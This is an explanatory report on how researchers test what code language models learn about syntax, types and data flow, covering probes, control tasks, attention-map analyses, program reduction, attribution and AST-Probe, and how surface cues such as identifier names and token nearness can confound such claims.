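# Confounding in claims about what syntax and semantics code models have learned

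## How a code model can seem to know syntax or types without knowing them

A code model is a language model trained wholly or partly on source code. Given the start of a program, it predicts the text that follows, and programmers use code models to complete, repair and write software. No one gives the model the grammar of Python or the rules of Java's type system during training. Researchers have therefore wanted to know how much it learns by itself about which parts of a program belong together, what kind of value a variable holds, and where that value came from.

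Many studies report that code models learn a good deal about syntax and types, but their evidence tends to be indirect. For example, a researcher predicts a variable's type from the model's internal values and concludes that the model has learned types. But programs also contain superficial hints about their syntax and types. Programmers name a running sum `total`, they use a variable soon after they define it, and their longer functions tend to have more complicated logic. A method that uses only these hints can score almost as well as one that analyzes the program itself, so researchers can't distinguish the two by score alone.

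### Six lines of Python

```
1  prices = [3, 5, 2]
2  total = 0
3  for price in prices:
4      total += price
5  average = total / len(prices)
6  print(average)
```

A model receives this program as a flat sequence of tokens. A token may be a keyword (`for`), a symbol (`+=`) or a piece of a name, so `prices` might arrive as `price` followed by `s`. Names the programmer chose, such as `total`, are called identifiers.

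A parser turns the same text into an abstract syntax tree (AST) that shows which parts belong to which construct. The loop is one node, and its children are the loop variable `price`, the list `prices` and a body that contains line 4. Line 5 is outside the loop, at the same level of the tree, although it directly follows line 4 in the text and only its indentation marks the difference.

The variable `average` has the type `float`, a number that can have a fractional part. The word "float" does not appear in the program, and every number in the program is whole. `average` is a float because dividing two whole numbers with `/` in Python gives a float.

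Data flow relates the places where a variable gets a value to the places where the program uses that value. One data-flow edge runs from `total` in line 4 to `total` in line 5. A tool that analyses the program without running it would usually draw another from line 2 to line 5, because if the list were empty, the loop would never run and `total` would still be zero. Renaming `total` to `x7` throughout does not change the tree, the types or the edges.

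### What researchers look at inside a model

Code models, like most current language models, are transformers. For every token, at every layer, a transformer computes a vector called the hidden state, often a few thousand numbers long. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, write the step as

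h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′ is the hidden state after attention has made its contribution. Attention moves information between tokens: each position spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it and takes in a mixture in those proportions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately.

Attention weights can be plotted as a map, where a heavy weight from `total` in line 5 to `total` in line 4 looks much like a data-flow edge. Attribution methods instead start from the output and score every input token for its influence on a prediction. Barez and colleagues caution that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some respond little even to changes in the model's parameters.

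A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of code from a model's hidden states, while the model stays fixed. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on programs not used to train it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to reconstruct each hidden state from a very large set of features. Its training rewards both accurate reconstruction and using few features at a time. People then name the features by looking at the inputs that activate them. A feature that activates on running sums may actually be responding to the word `total`.

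All of these methods observe the model, whereas an activation intervention changes its hidden states while it runs, to see whether the output changes as predicted. One kind of intervention removes a direction w from a hidden state h by projection, h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. Patching copies in part of a hidden state from a run on another program. Steering adds a fixed direction v, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.

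### Decodable, computed, used

"The model has learned types" can mean three different things, and papers often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the hidden states of programs the probe was not trained on. Held-out accuracy well above chance establishes this but little more. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that if the hidden states preserve the input without loss, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could recover the syntax tree by learning to parse the input itself.

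A stronger claim is that the model computed the property, making it easier to extract from the hidden states than from the program text. To support this claim, the probe has to do better on the model's hidden states than a similar classifier does on the bare tokens, on the obvious hints, or on the states of an untrained network. Probes on untrained networks can score almost as well as probes on trained ones. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that mixed ELMo's word vectors at random.

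The strongest claim is that the model uses the property to produce its output, which requires evidence from changing something and observing the effect on the output. A probe can't provide this evidence because it is trained separately from the model and has no access to what the model does next. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes experiments in which probes could predict a property even though it had the same value in all of the model's training examples and was therefore useless for the model's task.

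Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied a task close to code in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on nested strings such as `([{}])`. To close a bracket correctly, the model must identify the most recently opened bracket that is still open. A probe could decode the nesting depth, and on the harder versions of the task its predictions correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Removing the depth direction from the hidden states did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4 points.

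The model may still have used depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation, they found that depth and distance help to determine where attention goes. Removing information tests one route by which it could reach the output. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that an unchanged output does not show that the model ignores the information, because a copy elsewhere may have the same effect.

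The gap between decoding and use also appears in ordinary language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the relation between a concept and its parent in four of them. In one, Qwen3 14B, the relation could often be decoded reasonably well, but the directions found only weakly controlled which words the model predicted. Because of such gaps, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods should then confirm.

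Under some definitions of "represent", such as the one Harding proposed in 2023, a system represents a feature for a given task only if, among other conditions, it uses the information to perform that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) includes the objection that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general, and so less explanatory. The choice of definition doesn't affect the cases ahead, provided a study makes clear which of the three claims it is making.

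### Four surface cues, and a variable called `total`

A surface cue is a feature that anyone can see in the text without working out the property in question. Four such cues recur in research on code.

A model predicts common tokens well whatever else it has learned. Closing parentheses and colons are syntax, but they are also very common, so a high score on "syntax tokens" may owe more to how common these tokens are than to grammar. Barez and colleagues describe a parallel in natural language, where a probe for parts of speech can work by detecting how frequent a word is.

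A model can guess types and purposes from identifier names, because `count` is probably a whole number and `is_valid` is probably true or false. It can guess structure from how close together variables appear. The rule "link each variable to the previous place where the same name appears" finds the edge from line 4 to line 5 in the program above, though it misses the edge from line 2 to line 5. The same rule would find a large share of the edges in most simple code. Length also correlates with most other properties of code. Long functions tend to have deeper trees and more branches, so a probe for complexity may be measuring size.

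An invented example shows how far one cue can go. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 variables, half of them accumulators, which build up a result over the turns of a loop as `total` does above. The names fall out like this:

| | named `total` or `sum` | any other name |
|---|---|---|
| accumulator | 400 | 100 |
| not an accumulator | 50 | 450 |

The rule "accumulator if the name is `total` or `sum`, otherwise not" is right for 400 + 450 of the 1,000 variables, or 85%, even though it ignores what the programs do. Suppose a probe on the model's hidden states scores 88%. That is 30 more correct answers per thousand than the name rule gets, which is much weaker evidence that the model tracks accumulation than a comparison with 50% for random guessing would suggest.

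Very different probes can also score 88%. Of the 1,000 variables, 150 are exceptions to the name rule (100 accumulators with other names and 50 non-accumulators named `total` or `sum`). One probe might get all 850 ordinary variables right but only 30 of the exceptions. Another might get 765 of the ordinary variables and 115 of the exceptions, which also makes 880 correct answers. The first probe almost always follows the name rule, while the second has picked up something that still works when the name misleads.

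Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, call accumulators "gatherers", one of eleven roles a variable can play. Alongside their probes, they ran a classifier that was given only the variable's name.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Control tasks are the best-known safeguard for probes, but they address a different danger, that the probe learns the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one at each occurrence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. No language model can have learned random labels, so a probe that does well on them has recognised the words and memorised their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

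| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The linear and MLP probes are equally accurate, but the MLP could have got nearly all of its score by memorising. The linear probe was also about as accurate on the untrained network as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on ELMo's second layer relied much less on the identity of the words.

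In the accumulator example, the control task gives each of several hundred names a random label, so `total` may become "accumulator" and `sum` "not an accumulator". A simple probe cannot memorise them all and scores, say, 55%. If a probe has learned only to recognise `total` and `sum` but scores 85% on the real labels, its selectivity is a healthy 30 points. The control does not detect the probe's reliance on names, because random labels break the link between name and behaviour that produced its success. The control measures how well a probe memorises arbitrary pairs, and a cue that really does go with the label takes very little memorising.

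A probe can use the name even when the hidden state also contains the real property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, for a setting that favours the probe. In that setting, the hidden state divides cleanly into features z_p that depend on the property and other features z_m, and z_p alone separates the classes perfectly. Many linear probes end up at or close to the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples. If z_m also separates those nearest examples, giving z_m some weight widens the margin. The trained probe therefore computes w_p·z_p + w_m·z_m with a nonzero w_m, although the extra term does not improve its accuracy.

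How the control labels are assigned also matters. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) probed code models for types and drew a random control label for each token, whereas Hewitt and Liang drew one for each distinct word. Gorgone and Carcassi consider per-token labelling a reasonable approximation because their programs use freshly randomised names, but it leaves the probe nothing to memorise. Control accuracy stayed near chance, which is 12.5% for eight types, so selectivity was roughly accuracy minus 12.5 points and added little to the accuracy figure.

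Control tasks have also drawn older criticisms. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" either a noun or a verb and never both, whereas in real language it can be either. Names in code vary in a similar way, since `total` may be a running sum in one function and a constant in the next. Belinkov observes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. The same difficulty arises for properties of a whole function, such as its complexity.

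A researcher can build a control to target a specific cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of written-out reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the labels' relationship to position and removed their relationship to anything else. All 50 probes in the main analysis still outperformed this control. For the accumulators, a similar control would shuffle the labels within the `total`-or-`sum` group and within the remainder. The name rule would still score about 85%, so the probe at 88% would have a selectivity of 3 points.

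### Two meanings of "confounder"

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) explains structural causal models with an example that contains one. A structural causal model is a graph, with equations, that states which variables the researcher assumes to cause which. In the example, the confounder is the weather, which influences both the forecast and whether an employee brings an umbrella to work. The forecast also influences whether the employee brings an umbrella. Someone who compares days with a forecast of rain to days with a forecast of sun will overestimate the forecast's effect, because it also tends to rain on days when rain is forecast. To isolate that effect, one has to set the forecast regardless of the weather, as if forcing the weather station to announce sun. This intervention is written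 do(Forecast = sun).

Code length can be a confounder in the strict sense. Suppose the question is whether comments in a file make a model's predictions more accurate. Long files contain more comments and also give the model more text to predict from, so length influences both the treatment (comments) and the outcome (accuracy).

People who work with probes use "confounder" more loosely, for any surface cue correlated with the label. The name `total` is a confounder only in this sense, because renaming the variable would not change whether it accumulates. The programmer's plan for the variable causes both its name and its behaviour, and the name affects the model's hidden states and therefore the probe's output. If the variable's behaviour is the treatment and the probe's output is the outcome, the common cause is the plan, which nobody can observe. Comparing only variables with the same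 name would still help, because the name lies on the path from the plan to the probe. But a statistical correction has a causal meaning only after someone has drawn that causal graph and defended it. From here on, this report uses "confounder" in the strict sense and "surface cue" for the loose one.

### Remedies

The cases in the following sections illustrate five ways of dealing with surface cues. Most of these ways help to show that a model computed a property, but showing that the model uses the property requires an intervention, or editing the program and checking the model's own output.

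- A surface-only baseline is a classifier that sees just the name, the nearby text or the length. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a formal version, which measures what the hidden states add beyond a given baseline. Either way the comparison covers only the cues that someone thought to include.

- Matched examples make the cue useless. Keep all 150 awkward variables and draw 150 ordinary ones to balance them, so that each kind of name has as many accumulators as non-accumulators. The name rule drops to 50%. Of the two probes that tied at 88%, the one that had mostly learned names falls to 60%, and the other would be expected to stay near 83%.

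- Statistical adjustment keeps all the data, compares like with like (files of similar length, for instance) and averages the differences according to how common each length is. It estimates an average treatment effect, the mean change in an outcome when one sets the treatment, and it does so only if the assumed causal graph is right.

- Input edits change the program itself. Rename `total` to `x7`, and the probe's answer should stay the same. Keep the name but replace `total += price` with `total = price`, and the answer should flip, because the variable now holds only the latest price. An edit can bring in side effects of its own, such as names that no programmer would choose.

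- Activation interventions change the hidden states, and a careful study compares the result with an equally strong push in a random direction. They inherit a weakness from the probes that often supply the direction. If a probe has mixed the name with the behaviour, as Kumar and colleagues showed it may, then removing its direction damages both, and a drop in the model's performance does not reveal which of them the model was relying on.

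## Attention maps and token attribution: nearness and a few telling tokens

In source code, the tokens closest to a given token are usually also related to it in the syntax tree. An attention head that always attends to the next token can therefore appear to follow the grammar. Nearness is thus the main surface cue to rule out when comparing attention maps with syntax.

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) compared attention with syntax in CodeBERT, a code model from 2020, and GraphCodeBERT, a variant that also learns from data-flow edges. They concluded that the two align strongly. Each model has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, and every head produces its own attention map.

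### From an attention map to a score

The method turns the attention map and the program into two graphs over the same tokens. In the attention graph, token i has an edge to token j if the weight α_ij exceeds a threshold, which Wan and colleagues set at 0.3. In the syntax graph, two tokens have an edge if they share a parent in the tree. For example, `total`, `+=` and `price` in line 4 of the six-line program share an assignment node as their parent, so each pair has an edge.

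- Precision is the share of attention edges that are also syntax edges.
- Recall is the share of syntax edges that are also attention edges.
- The F-score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

For attention, Wan and colleagues reported only precision. On 5,000 code snippets, the best head in CodeBERT reached 67.25% and the best in GraphCodeBERT reached 59%.

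High precision alone is easy to obtain. Line 1 of the program, `prices = [3, 5, 2]`, has nine tokens. Two of them, `prices` and `=`, belong to the assignment, and the seven from `[` to `]` belong to the list, which makes 1 + 21 = 22 related pairs. A head that attends only to the next token produces eight edges. Seven are correct, and the other, from `=` to `[`, joins tokens with different parents. The head's precision is 87.5%, but its recall is 7 out of 22, or 32%.

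*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in real models. The researchers reran the analysis on 3,000 Python programs, with models of 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. The attention heads with the highest precision often did little more than attend to the next token, which is nearly always syntactically related to the current one unless a line break separates them.

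However, this objection does not directly explain the 67.25%, because Wan and colleagues state in a footnote that they did not count adjacent tokens as related. A next-token head would therefore have gained nothing. But the same problem arises with tokens that are two apart. In the same line of code, a head that always attends two tokens ahead draws seven edges, and five of them are correct. Its precision under the stricter rule is 71%, although, like the next-token head, it encodes nothing about what a list is.

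Wan and colleagues also checked for heads that attend to fixed positions. They measured how much each head's weights at a given pair of positions vary between programs. The weights of their best CodeBERT head varied a great deal, so a fixed offset is an unlikely explanation, but other shallow patterns remain possible. For example, a head that attends from each comma to the nearest other comma would also have weights that vary between programs, and it would score well on lists.

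Wan and colleagues' attention scores lack a baseline like the one used in research on English, and one would help here. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studied subject-tracking heads selected for finding a verb's subject at least 10% more often than a guess at the subject's most common position.

In another experiment, which did have baselines, they built trees directly from the models without training a probe, repeatedly splitting a program between the two neighbouring tokens whose attention patterns or hidden states differed most. A rule that ignores the tokens and always branches to the right matched the real trees with an F-score of 26.4. CodeBERT reached 45.4 and GraphCodeBERT 51.3, while CodeBERT's word vectors, before any attention, reached 19.1. This is better evidence than the 67.25%, but the baselines did not include a rule that splits at line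 ends and punctuation, and such a rule might also beat right-branching.

### How much syntax the best heads cover

Anand and colleagues' more serious objection concerns recall. At a threshold of 0.3, the analysis discards more than 99.5% of all attention weights, and in CodeBERT it keeps only 0.14%. A small fraction is expected, because the weights at each position add up to 1 and so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a program of 300 tokens, that is at most 1% of the weights. But this limit also means that the analysis can draw at most three edges from each token for a given head, and a token in a long list is related to many more tokens than that.

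The F-score was highest at a threshold of 0.05 for most heads, so Anand and colleagues used that threshold and picked the head with the highest F-score in each layer. Those heads recovered about 30–40% of the syntax edges and about 50% of the data-flow edges.

Name matching, the data-flow shortcut described earlier, could account for part of the 50%. It would find many of the "comes from" edges in the data-flow graph, but not the "computed from" edges, such as the one between `average` and `total`. Anand and colleagues did not measure how well name matching would do.

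They concluded that attention does not encode most code relations. But they measured recall for one head at a time, and a layer has a dozen or more. If one head links brackets and another links function arguments, each has low recall even though together they cover much of the tree.

### Keywords and identifiers

For the study's best-known finding, Anand and colleagues compared the attention graphs with the complete syntax graph and with a reduced one that kept only relations among keywords, operators and punctuation. They measured graph edit distance, the number of edges one must add or delete to turn one graph into the other, and divided it by the number of tokens. The complete graph was 1.5 to 2 times as far from the attention graphs as the reduced one. They inferred that the models fail to link syntactic tokens with identifiers. In one CodeBERT head, for instance, `if` attends to the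 related token `is` but not to the related variable `ignore`.

The inference is too strong. If every token stays matched to itself, each added edge lowers the distance by one if the attention graph contains it and raises the distance by one if not. A higher distance therefore shows only that more than half of the added edges are missing from that head. Some of the added edges also join two identifiers, like `total` and `price` in line 4.

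For hidden states, Anand and colleagues used DirectProbe, which doesn't require training a classifier. It takes pairs of tokens with known labels and groups their hidden states into separate clusters, each with one label. It then assigns new pairs to these clusters and checks whether the labels match. If a property needs more clusters than it has labels, the model encodes it non-linearly, and a linear probe may miss part of it.

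Their three tasks are to predict whether a keyword and an identifier share a parent in the tree, how many steps apart the two are (from 2 to 6), and whether data flows between two identifiers. The table gives accuracy on the last layer, averaged over the labels.

| Model | Parameters | Tree distance | Shared parent | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 220M | 66.6% | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| CodeT5+, version for summaries and search | 220M | 51.0% | 66.0% | 77.3% |
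| CodeT5+ | 770M | 63.4% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| CodeT5+ | 2B | 55.0% | 70.5% | 81.3% |
| CodeGen | 3.7B | 61.0% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| *Random guessing* | | *20.0%* | *50.0%* | *33.3%* |

From the tree-distance results, Anand and colleagues conclude that the hidden states do not contain enough information to tell common syntactic structures apart. Every model scores well above chance, however, so this conclusion depends on how much information counts as enough. The scores could also reflect nearness in the text rather than syntax. The function's name, for example, always comes before the parameters in the text and is two steps from `def` in the tree, while an ordinary parameter is three steps away and a parameter with a default value is four. DirectProbe avoids the risk of a probe memorising its labels, but its clusters can still form around a cue such as nearness.

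The evidence for non-linear encoding is also mixed. In most tests there were more clusters than labels. But for the distance between a keyword and an identifier, four of the larger models produced five clusters for five labels, which counts as linear by the study's criterion.

### Whether larger models encode less

Anand and colleagues also claim that models with billions of parameters encode significantly less about code than models with a few hundred million. The table offers limited support for this claim. Within the CodeT5+ family, accuracy on tree distance falls by about 12 points from the smallest model to the largest, but it differs by about 16 points between two models of the same size that were trained differently. Accuracy on data flow hardly changes with size.

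The larger models also differ in design. The 2B version of CodeT5+ has a different architecture from the smaller versions, and CodeGen's heads can attend only to earlier tokens, while CodeBERT's can attend to both earlier and later ones. Design is a confounder in the strict sense, because developers' design choices affect both a model's size and how it stores syntax. A fair test would train models of several sizes in the same way.

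The claim dates from 2024 and covers models released between 2020 and 2023, the largest of which is small by the standards of 2026. *Less Is More* (2026) still cites it as a general finding to explain why language models write unreliable queries for program-analysis tools, "regardless of model scale".

Later evidence is mixed, and none of it repeats the comparison under equal conditions:

- Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, studied how CodeLlama-7B, about twice the size of the largest model in Anand and colleagues' study, closes nested parentheses. Two heads attended mainly to the innermost call that was still open, such as `str`. That is a link between punctuation and an identifier, of the kind supposed to be missing. One head consistently favoured the correct number of parentheses, while the other always favoured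 exactly two. The prompts were 168 artificial lines of Python, and the authors calculated the heads' contributions without intervening on them.

- *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) had models write out data-flow graphs for Java programs. After fine-tuning on the same data, CodeLlama did about as well as jam, a smaller model, though it was much better at summarising code. This suggests that size helps little on such tasks, which is a weaker claim than that it hurts.

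- *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that probes read syntax best from the early and late layers of two code models and worst from the middle ones. Comparing models at a single layer can therefore be misleading, since models of different depths may be at different points on this curve.

- In small networks trained on syntax trees, *DeepCodeProbe* (2024) found that the syntax a probe could recover first rose with size and then declined, possibly because of overfitting.

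### Why low recall does not mean missing syntax

Attention weights show only part of what a head contributes. At each position, the head sums α_ij f(x_j) over the tokens it attends to, where α_ij is the attention weight on token j and f transforms that token's hidden state x_j. A token with a large weight but a tiny f(x_j) therefore contributes almost nothing. To account for this, Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, scored CodeBERT's heads on the size of α_ij f(x_j) instead of the weight alone. The best head's agreement with Python syntax rose from 54.8% to 83.4% in layer 2 and from 38.8% to 76.7% in layer 4, although it fell slightly in a few layers. These figures are again precision and share its weaknesses, but they show that maps of the weights alone can understate how well a head follows syntax.

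Information can also travel in two steps. If `is` takes in information from the variable `ignore` at one layer and `if` attends to `is` at the next, `if` receives information about the variable without attending to it. An attention graph of any single head would not show this route.

Good alignment also does not show that the model uses a head for syntax. Timkey and Linzen tested this in GPT-2, an English language model, using sentences such as "The flower by the bed is…", which can continue with "blooming" (the flower) or "made" (the bed). They forced the four subject-tracking heads to attend only to the wrong noun. On a scale where 1 means that the model treats the right noun as the subject and 0 the wrong one, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, still well above the midpoint. This drop was not significantly larger than the drop from redirecting four random heads, but a second measure,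 based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a significant difference. Only an intervention could distinguish this case from the bracket experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which blocking a single attention link ruined the model's accuracy.

Attention graphs can be useful for predicting errors whether or not they represent syntax. *CodeTD* (2026) uses them to detect faulty generated code, based on the observation that correct code is more strongly connected to the prompt.

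### Deleting tokens while the prediction holds

Program reduction does not require access to a model's internals. It deletes as much of a program as possible and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, adapted a debugging technique that finds the smallest input that still triggers a bug. The procedure is as follows:

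1. Record the model's prediction for the full program, and split the program into two parts.
2. Try each part by itself, then the program without each part.
3. If one of these gives the same prediction, continue from that smaller program.
4. If none does, split the program into smaller parts and try again.
5. Stop when deleting any single token would change the prediction.

They applied it to four networks, each trained for one task. Code2Vec and Code2Seq predict the name of a Java method from its body. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, find a variable used in the wrong place in a Python function.

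| Network | Task | Deletable tokens removed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | method name | 62.4% |
| Code2Seq | method name | 61.2% |
| Recurrent network | misused variable | 93.6% |
| Transformer | misused variable | 89.4% |

Some tokens could not be removed. The method-name networks accept only code that parses, and the variable-misuse task requires every occurrence of a variable because the answer points to one of them. So the variable-misuse networks needed little beyond the variable names.

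One of the Java methods sets up a screen in an Android app, and its correct name is `onCreate`. The procedure reduced it to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and Code2Vec still predicted the right name with a score of 0.79. The reduced code no longer referred to Android, but its body still called `onCreate`. Code2Vec receives each program as a set of paths through its syntax tree, so even a network that is given the syntax directly can rely on a single identifier.

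The networks' wrong predictions stayed the same with 64.8% of tokens deleted, and their correct predictions with 62.9% deleted. Correct predictions apparently depended on about as much of the input as wrong ones.

### Can a nonsense program show what a model relies on?

An obvious objection is that no network was trained on anything like `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. A network must still output a prediction for such nonsense, but that prediction may be poor evidence of how it handles real code. The search makes this worse because it tries about 350 candidates for each Java method and keeps those that preserve the prediction, some of which may do so only by chance.

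Rabin and colleagues regard the strangeness as part of the result. In their view, the networks rely on small patterns and hardly at all on whether a function is complete and well formed. They add that the patterns are often sensible. For example, using a variable before assigning it a value is a good sign of a bug.

*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022), a follow-up, deletes whole branches of the syntax tree so that every candidate is grammatical. This method removed 20% more tokens on average than token-by-token deletion. But grammatical fragments can still be very unusual programs, so it only partly answers the objection.

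In the same study, Rabin and colleagues renamed one variable at a time to `var`, which changed 11–14% of predictions on full programs but 31–65% on reduced ones. The full programs evidently contained other evidence that kept the predictions stable and that the reduction removed. A reduced program therefore shows which tokens are enough for a prediction, but not that the network relied on those tokens alone when given the original program.

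More than one set of tokens can be enough to preserve a prediction. For a method called `main`, deleting single characters left the identifier `Main`, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting branches left the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues also list "key" tokens, which appear in at least half of the reduced programs for a given name, and these lists need careful reading too. With the grammatical method, Code2Seq's only key token for both `setUp` and `init` is `void`. That token can't distinguish the two names, and it may have survived only because a Java method must declare a return type.

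Even so, if a few tokens are enough to name a method or find a bug, high accuracy on these tasks doesn't by itself show that a network has analysed the whole function.

### Names that belong to one project

Attribution methods avoid some of this trouble because they can be applied to complete programs. In *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT to infer types in TypeScript and to detect security vulnerabilities, then scored each token with integrated gradients. This method moves from an input of all zeros to the real input in small steps (50 in this study) and averages how strongly the prediction responds to each token along the way. The intermediate inputs are not real programs either, although the final one is.

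Names that programmers had made up often received high attribution scores in CodeBERT. In type inference, 74.8% of examples had such a name among their three highest-scoring tokens, but only 12.8% had one as the single highest, so the result depends heavily on how many tokens are counted. In vulnerability detection, the top three tokens were all made-up names in 48.1% of examples, so none of them was a relevant function such as `malloc`, which allocates memory. The frequency of made-up names may explain part of this, since they make up 51.8% of the vocabulary, but they are still over-represented, at 86.9% of the top 1% of tokens.

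Li and colleagues explain this with a measure of how far a word w is tied both to a label l and to particular projects:

p(l | w) × log(number of projects / number of projects containing w)

Suppose `isFatal` appears in 2 of 100 projects and is always a Boolean (a true-or-false value). Its score for that type is 1 × log 50, or about 3.9. The word `false` is much better evidence of a Boolean, but it scores zero if it appears in every project. Words with high scores also tended to receive high attribution, so the model seemed to favour clues that would not carry over to other projects.

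The model's accuracy fell on projects it had not seen, from 62.9% to 51.2% for types and from 81.7% to 64.0% for vulnerabilities. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the attribution scores, because it measures what the model gets right, but it does not show that names are the main cause. When Li and colleagues also trained the model on programs edited to mislead it without changing what the programs do, accuracy for types rose by 14.8 points on such programs but recovered only 2.8 of the nearly 12 points lost on unseen projects. Adding their own method, which pushes the model to treat variables in similar code alike, raised accuracy by another 1.2 points on the edited programs and lowered it by half a point on unseen projects. Different projects also use different libraries and coding habits, which may account for much of the remaining gap.

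## Probes that recover syntax trees and program complexity

An attention map can show which tokens a model links, but a syntax tree also labels each group of tokens as a loop, an assignment, a list and so on. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to recover the complete labelled tree from a model's hidden states rather than its attention weights. The probe worked well enough for them to conclude that code models encode syntax in a "syntactic subspace", a small set of directions within their hidden states.

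Token identity could also explain a probe's success at recovering syntax trees. The word `break` always marks a break statement, and `if` usually begins an if statement, so a probe that can identify these words can predict part of the tree from them alone.

### From a tree to three lists and back

A simple probe can output numbers and labels but not a tree, so the tree has to be flattened. Hernández López and colleagues begin by giving every branching node exactly two children. They merge a node that has only one child with that child, and they break up larger groups by inserting empty nodes. Three lists then describe the binary tree completely:

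- d has one number for each pair of neighbouring tokens, the height of the lowest node that contains both.
- c has the label of that node.
- u has an entry for each token, and it is blank unless some node contains that token and nothing else.

Their small example is a block with two statements, `selected = element` and `break`. It has four tokens and therefore three pairs of neighbours.

| Neighbours | d | c |
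|---|---|---|
| `selected` and `=` | 2 | assignment |
| `=` and `element` | 1 | (inserted empty node) |
| `element` and `break` | 3 | block |

The list u is blank for the first three tokens and has "break statement" for `break`. Cutting the tokens at the largest distance and repeating on each piece rebuilds the tree. The distance of 3 separates `break` from the rest, and the distance of 2 then separates `selected` from `= element`. Deleting the empty node puts `selected`, `=` and `element` back side by side under the assignment. Only the ranking of the distances matters, so 20, 10 and 30 would give the same tree.

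The probe has to predict these lists from the hidden states h_i, which have 768 numbers each in the models tested. It learns a matrix B whose rows are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so that B h_i gives the position of token i within a smaller subspace. The predicted distance between two neighbours is

d_i = ‖B h_(i−1) − B h_i‖²

The probe also learns one vector for each label. For c, it picks the label whose vector has the largest dot product with the difference between the two projected states, and for u it does the same with the single projected state. Training penalises wrong labels and distances in the wrong order. Each decision uses the hidden states of at most two neighbouring tokens, so any information it uses about the rest of the program must already be in those states.

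### Scores and baselines

For each of three languages, Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 code snippets from the public CodeSearchNet collection and tested it on 4,000 others. A predicted node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token all match. If a probe labels the assignment in the example as an "augmented assignment" (`+=`) and misses the break statement, two of the three nodes it predicts are correct, and it has found two of the four real nodes.

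The table gives F-scores for the best layer of each model, with a subspace of 128 dimensions.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's word vectors, before any attention | 35.7 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| CodeBERT's word vectors plus random layers | 37.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English | 68.4 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| CodeBERTa | 66.8 | 64.6 | 78.5 |
| CodeT5 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
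| CodeBERT | 75.1 | 71.9 | 81.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5 | 72.0 | 82.2 |

The best layers were mostly in the middle. They were layer 4 or 5 for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT and layers 6 to 8 for CodeT5, and each of these three models has 12 layers.

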